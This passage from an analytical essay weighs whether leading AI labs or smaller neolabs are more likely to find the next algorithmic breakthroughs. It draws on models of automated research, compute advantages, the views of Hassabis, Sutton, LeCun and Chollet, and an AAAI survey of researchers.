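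The paper also offers a formula that doesn't rely on surveys. It multiplies the share of research spending used to run AI systems by a factor for how far a better model can substitute for more copies. Older data put this factor between 0.15 and 0.3. If a tenth of research spending went on agents, each point would be worth 1.5 to 3 per cent. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, between half and all of research spending would have to go on agents.

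Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. In the usual model, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that can only partly replace one another, and AI can do some share of them, α (alpha). Even with unlimited agents, research effort can't exceed

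L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where *L* is the number of human researchers and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for σ, unlimited agents could raise research effort about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks. If it could do only 26 per cent, the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic, the limit would be about 2.2-fold. The second figure is only a rough guide, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work. The formula shows what a budget can't buy. Extra agents bring a lab closer to the limit, but only a wider range of abilities raises it.

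Tadepalli then ran simulations with many plausible values for the inputs, and progress accelerated by itself in 49 per cent of them. In four fifths of the simulations, the efficiency of AI systems constrained progress more than the range of tasks they could do. But this result assumes that AI takes over the remaining human tasks at a steady rate as technology improves. If choosing research directions is much harder to automate than the other tasks, the range of tasks could become the tighter constraint. The model also leaves out experimental compute, which may limit research even when agents are plentiful.

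### Whether automation widens the lead

In the earlier example of a tight labour market, spending ten times as much on researchers brought in only about twice as many. If a lab can rent or build enough chips at a steady price, spending ten times as much on agents brings in ten times as many. Automation could therefore turn a twofold advantage in research labour into a tenfold one, though only for the work that agents can do. Forethought expects automated researchers to outnumber leading human ones by orders of magnitude soon after AI can do all the research. Since the number of automated researchers depends on compute, the labs with the most chips would gain the most.

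Frontier labs also use their best models first, and may never sell access to some of the models' abilities. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5, are the same model with different restrictions. Fable 5 is designed to give worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI, according to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*. A neolab that pays for Fable 5 therefore gets a weaker assistant for AI research than Anthropic's staff can use.

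The value of such a head start depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a lab's agents double its pace of progress and a rival gets equally good agents six months later. The first lab is then ahead by what used to be six months of progress. After that the gap stops growing, and at the new pace the rival could cover the same ground in three months. The lead would keep growing if the acceleration sustained itself, or if revenue from better models let the leader buy more chips to run more agents. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this revenue feedback as already under way within individual AI companies, and warns that small differences in technical skill between them could become large differences in capability.

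If the easy gains soon run out, having more agents would give a lab only a limited advantage. In the apple-picking model, a lab with ten times as many agents finds the easy improvements sooner, but its rivals find them later or copy them. Agents may even help a small lab more in one respect, because they can do the work of many engineers it could never have hired. Discovery Loop is betting on this. Small labs can also run agents on open models such as Alibaba's Qwen, which no frontier lab can restrict, although these agents may be less capable.

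Automation is therefore more likely to widen the leading labs' advantage in routine improvements than in breakthroughs. A company with a few good researchers and rented AI agents can test many unusual ideas if small trials are enough, but it still has to pay for any run near frontier scale.

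## What researchers and forecasters say

Most people who know enough to judge whether the labs will find new methods have a stake in the answer, because they work for a lab, compete with one, or have built a career on one approach to AI. Their confidence therefore deserves less weight than their reasons, which readers can check against the evidence.

### Hassabis and the case for the large labs

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in *The future of intelligence*, a December 2025 episode of the company's podcast, that if AI needed more innovations, he would back his own lab to make them because it had the "broadest and deepest research bench". He said that the company put about half of its effort into scaling and half into innovation. He expected to need both to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He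 thought that returns to scaling were diminishing but that it had not reached a limit.

Hassabis offered the half-and-half split as a loose description and didn't say whether he was counting people, chips or money. "Innovation" could also include routine efficiency gains, so readers can't tell from the split how much DeepMind spends on untried methods.

He went further in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, transcribed in Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the Industrial Revolution*. He said the last set of ideas was running out, so labs able to invent new algorithms would gain a bigger advantage over the next few years. He also said researchers have to test a new idea at a reasonable scale, because otherwise it may not work in the main system. Sutskever thinks such tests need less compute, and each man's view suits the amount of compute his company had at the time.

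To support his case, Hassabis credited Google and DeepMind with about 90 per cent of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry, which looks too high. Cottier and colleagues put Google's share at 54 per cent in a count that left out purely academic innovations. Google or DeepMind researchers took part in two of the eight original discoveries in the earlier table of breakthroughs.

Hassabis's forecast also assumes that labs will find new ideas quickly. He put the chance that breakthroughs are still missing at 50/50, and saw a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. If "very good" means 75 per cent, labs would need at least a 50 per cent chance of finding any missing breakthroughs in that time, even if AGI were certain to arrive by then with nothing missing (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). In the earlier model of a single discovery with six bands of difficulty, the chance was 40 per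 cent if research effort tripled every year and 14 per cent if it stayed level. The six bands were only an illustration, but for the chance to reach 50 per cent, the problem would have to be easier than in that model or effort would have to more than triple each year.

In December he had called the ability to keep learning after training a "critical missing piece" for AGI. That is consistent with the 50/50 estimate only if he thinks labs might develop this ability by improving existing methods.

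Anthropic relies more on current methods, with Claude doing a growing share of the work to improve them. A lab that expects current methods to be enough has little reason to fund alternatives, so it will have fewer ready if those methods fall short.

### Sutton, LeCun and Chollet

Richard Sutton invented many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning and shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for that work. He is chief scientific adviser at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told Patel that AI was "subject to bandwagons and fashions" and had lost track of the basics.

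He objects that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen if they act. He thinks an intelligent system needs a goal, so that it can tell better actions from worse ones, and must keep learning from the results of its actions. He also thinks nothing in the standard training procedure favours solutions that carry over to new problems. When a model does generalise well, he credits the researchers who kept adjusting it until it did.

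Patel replied that labs already use reinforcement learning to give language models goals, such as solving olympiad mathematics problems, and asked why they couldn't build on that. Sutton answered that mathematical consequences can be computed, while facts about the world have to be learned from experience. He said that starting from human knowledge has always failed in practice, though it doesn't have to. He suggested, while admitting he was speculating, that researchers become attached to that approach and lose to people using methods that scale better.

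Sutton and Hassabis draw different lessons from DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo started from human games, while its successor, AlphaZero, learned only from its own play and did better. Sutton attributes the improvement to dropping the human knowledge. Hassabis compares today's language models to AlphaGo and thinks an AlphaZero-like system, which discovers knowledge for itself, could come next. The history supports Hassabis on one point, since starting with human games did not stop DeepMind from later building a system without them. But he concedes that Go was much easier because it was just a game.

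LeCun and Hassabis also disagree about whether language models will remain the foundation of AI. LeCun's company is developing world models as a different route to human-level AI. Hassabis is enthusiastic about world models too, but he told Stebbings that he expects anything new to be built on today's large models. If Hassabis is right, a frontier lab's models, training data and software will keep much of their value after the next breakthrough. If LeCun or Sutton is right, the lab will still have its chips and many of its researchers, but a newcomer will have less to catch up on.

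Even then, chips could matter a great deal. In his best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues that general methods that can use ever more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. By that reasoning, whoever has the most compute would also have an advantage with a successor to language models. Sutton mainly criticizes what the labs are doing with their resources, and much less the size of those resources.

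In a 2024 interview, the AI researcher François Chollet complained about the resources going to language models, which he said had "sucked the oxygen out of the room." He saw them as an off-ramp on the path to AGI. By his account, about a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. Chollet has since co-founded Ndea, a research company pursuing a different approach, so he has a stake in the answer.

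The evidence supports only part of Chollet's claim. The study by Klinger and colleagues fits his complaint about variety, but the estimates of algorithmic efficiency don't show slower progress than in the mid-2010s. He could still be right about new ideas, since much of the measured efficiency gain came from the transformer alone.

### Does a good idea find money?

In late 2025, two participants on the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether the investment boom had increased funding for exploratory research. The exchange began with *If an AI financial bubble popped, how much would that change*, a question about whether a crash would alter people's expectations of AGI.

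One participant argued that investors' money, well-funded competitors and mass adoption had created good conditions for new ideas, and that anyone in or around the labs with a good idea for building AGI would find the money to try it. The participant pointed to DeepMind's thousands of papers and was sure that much of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic also counted as fundamental research.

The other participant had a "vague impression" that about 99 per cent of the capital invested in AI over three years was going toward turning language models into products. They said fundamental research might be no easier to fund than before, and that DeepMind might even have cut back on it after its 2023 merger with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. They also asked why a lab that expected to reach AGI by 2026 or 2027 through scaling would pay for unrelated research that couldn't become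 a product for at least three years.

The sceptic's examples were mostly second-hand. Andrej Karpathy rejoined OpenAI in 2023 hoping to do fundamental research and, according to the sceptic, found that the company wanted him to work on products. The sceptic also paraphrased a remark by Sutton that basic research is hard to fund, without identifying the interview. The history of o1 is evidence against this view, since OpenAI's leaders kept funding reasoning research through years of failures. The accounts of OpenAI could both be true, because managers can protect one long-term project while moving other people to products.

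The two sides disagree less than it seems, because exploratory research can get a smaller share of a growing budget and still get more money. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. If 10 per cent of it went to untried methods in 2024, spending on them would have fallen in 2025 only if their share dropped below 5.6 per cent.

Settling the argument would require knowing how many chip-hours and how much of its researchers' time each lab spent on untried methods in 2022 and in a recent year. Dollar totals alone could mislead, because experiments have become more expensive. Outside the labs, the most useful figure would be the number of serious proposals that failed to find funding. These are harder to count than the neolabs that raised money, because they leave no comparable record.

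In 2026, LeCun's company and other neolabs, such as Flapping Airplanes, raised large sums for unorthodox ideas, which favoured the optimist's view. The sceptic had pointed out that Sutton can get funding because of his reputation, while less famous researchers might not. That remains a concern because many neolab founders are well known.

The money could also disappear. The original question described how circular deals can make the industry look healthier than it is: if Nvidia gives OpenAI a dollar and OpenAI gives it back, both can book a dollar of revenue without new demand from customers. Nvidia has also invested in many neolabs, so a crash could cut funding for both the frontier labs and many of their challengers. One reply noted that a crash wouldn't show that the technology had stalled, because export controls or one disappointing product can burst a bubble. The big technology companies'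 investment showed no sign of a crash by the third quarter of 2026.

### The AAAI survey

The most widely quoted survey on scaling appears in a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents from the AAAI community, of whom 67 per cent gave academia as their main affiliation and 19 per cent worked in corporate research. About a fifth of respondents were students.

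In the survey, 76 per cent of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, presented this as a verdict that the industry was spending its money on a dead end, but respondents weren't asked about that. Someone who doubts that scaling will produce AGI can still think it will produce very useful systems. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed the result to language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

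The answers may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer. About 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, 36 per cent those for AAAI's chapter on public perceptions of AI, *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31 per cent those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If the AGI questions drew a similar response, about 150 to 260 people answered them. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of five to seven percentage points, too small to change the result.

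Self-selection is a bigger problem, and AAAI warns about it. Of those who chose the questions on physical AI, 74 per cent said the topic was at least somewhat relevant to their own research, and people seldom think their own speciality is unimportant. In that group, 75 per cent agreed that a physical body was important for the future of AI research. The same problem affects the questions most relevant to whether AI needs new methods, because AAAI's community includes many people who have spent their careers on symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic. Among those who answered the reasoning questions, 62 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of respondents didn't think neural networks alone would match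 human intelligence.

Corporate researchers could also hold quite different views from other respondents without changing the overall figure much. If they made up 19 per cent of respondents and were evenly split, the overall figure would still be 76 per cent if 82 per cent of everyone else were doubtful. Respondents who gave scaling a 25 per cent chance and those who gave it 5 per cent might also both tick "unlikely", so the answers don't show how doubtful they were.

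The survey therefore supports the premise that AGI will need new ideas, at least in the opinion of a mostly academic group. It offers little evidence about who will find them. A respondent could think that scaling will fail and that Google DeepMind will invent what comes next, which is close to Hassabis's view.

In forecasts from 2026, Stanford's panel expected progress to depend more on better algorithms but did not settle who would find them. FutureSearch favoured OpenAI and Anthropic over the neolabs, but only on the assumption that scaling continues.

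### How the forecasts have fared

Predictions that scaling would soon stop improving models have done badly so far. Hannah Fry, who interviewed Hassabis for Google DeepMind, recalled a lot of such talk in late 2024. Google's Gemini 3 then led on a range of benchmarks in late 2025, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell faster in 2026 than before. A forecast that scaling will stop working eventually is harder to refute because it gives no date.

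Optimists' forecasts also have a mixed record. In April 2026, Hassabis told Stebbings that the three or four leading labs were starting to pull away from the rest. By October, Meta had nearly caught the leader on the Artificial Analysis index and had overtaken Google. But Hassabis was talking about the next few years, and a new method wouldn't affect a test index until someone had built a strong model with it. He also said that DeepMind, founded in 2010, was on track to reach AGI about 20 years after its founding, which nobody can check until around 2030.

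The AAAI result is even harder to score, because the meaning of "current AI approaches" keeps changing. Labs now spend far more on reinforcement learning than they did at the time of the survey. If a system trained this way reached AGI, the sceptics could call it a new approach, and the optimists could call it a scaled-up version of an old one.

Agreement inside a lab is weak evidence, since people who lose faith in a method tend to leave. LeCun left Meta, and Sutskever left OpenAI. Statements that go against a speaker's interests are stronger evidence. Hassabis admits that returns are diminishing and that there is an even chance that further breakthroughs are needed, while Anthropic accepts that it might need to replace the transformer. On the other side, Sutton told Patel that he was surprised by how well neural networks handle language.

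People with opposing interests also describe similar gaps. Sutskever says models generalise much worse than people, Sutton says they don't learn from experience, and Hassabis says they are inconsistent and stop learning after training. All three know the same research, so their views aren't independent, but together they are better evidence that new ideas are needed than any one alone. They disagree about where those ideas will come from. Hassabis would back DeepMind, Sutskever is betting on his own company, and Sutton looks to the kind of learning he has worked on for decades.
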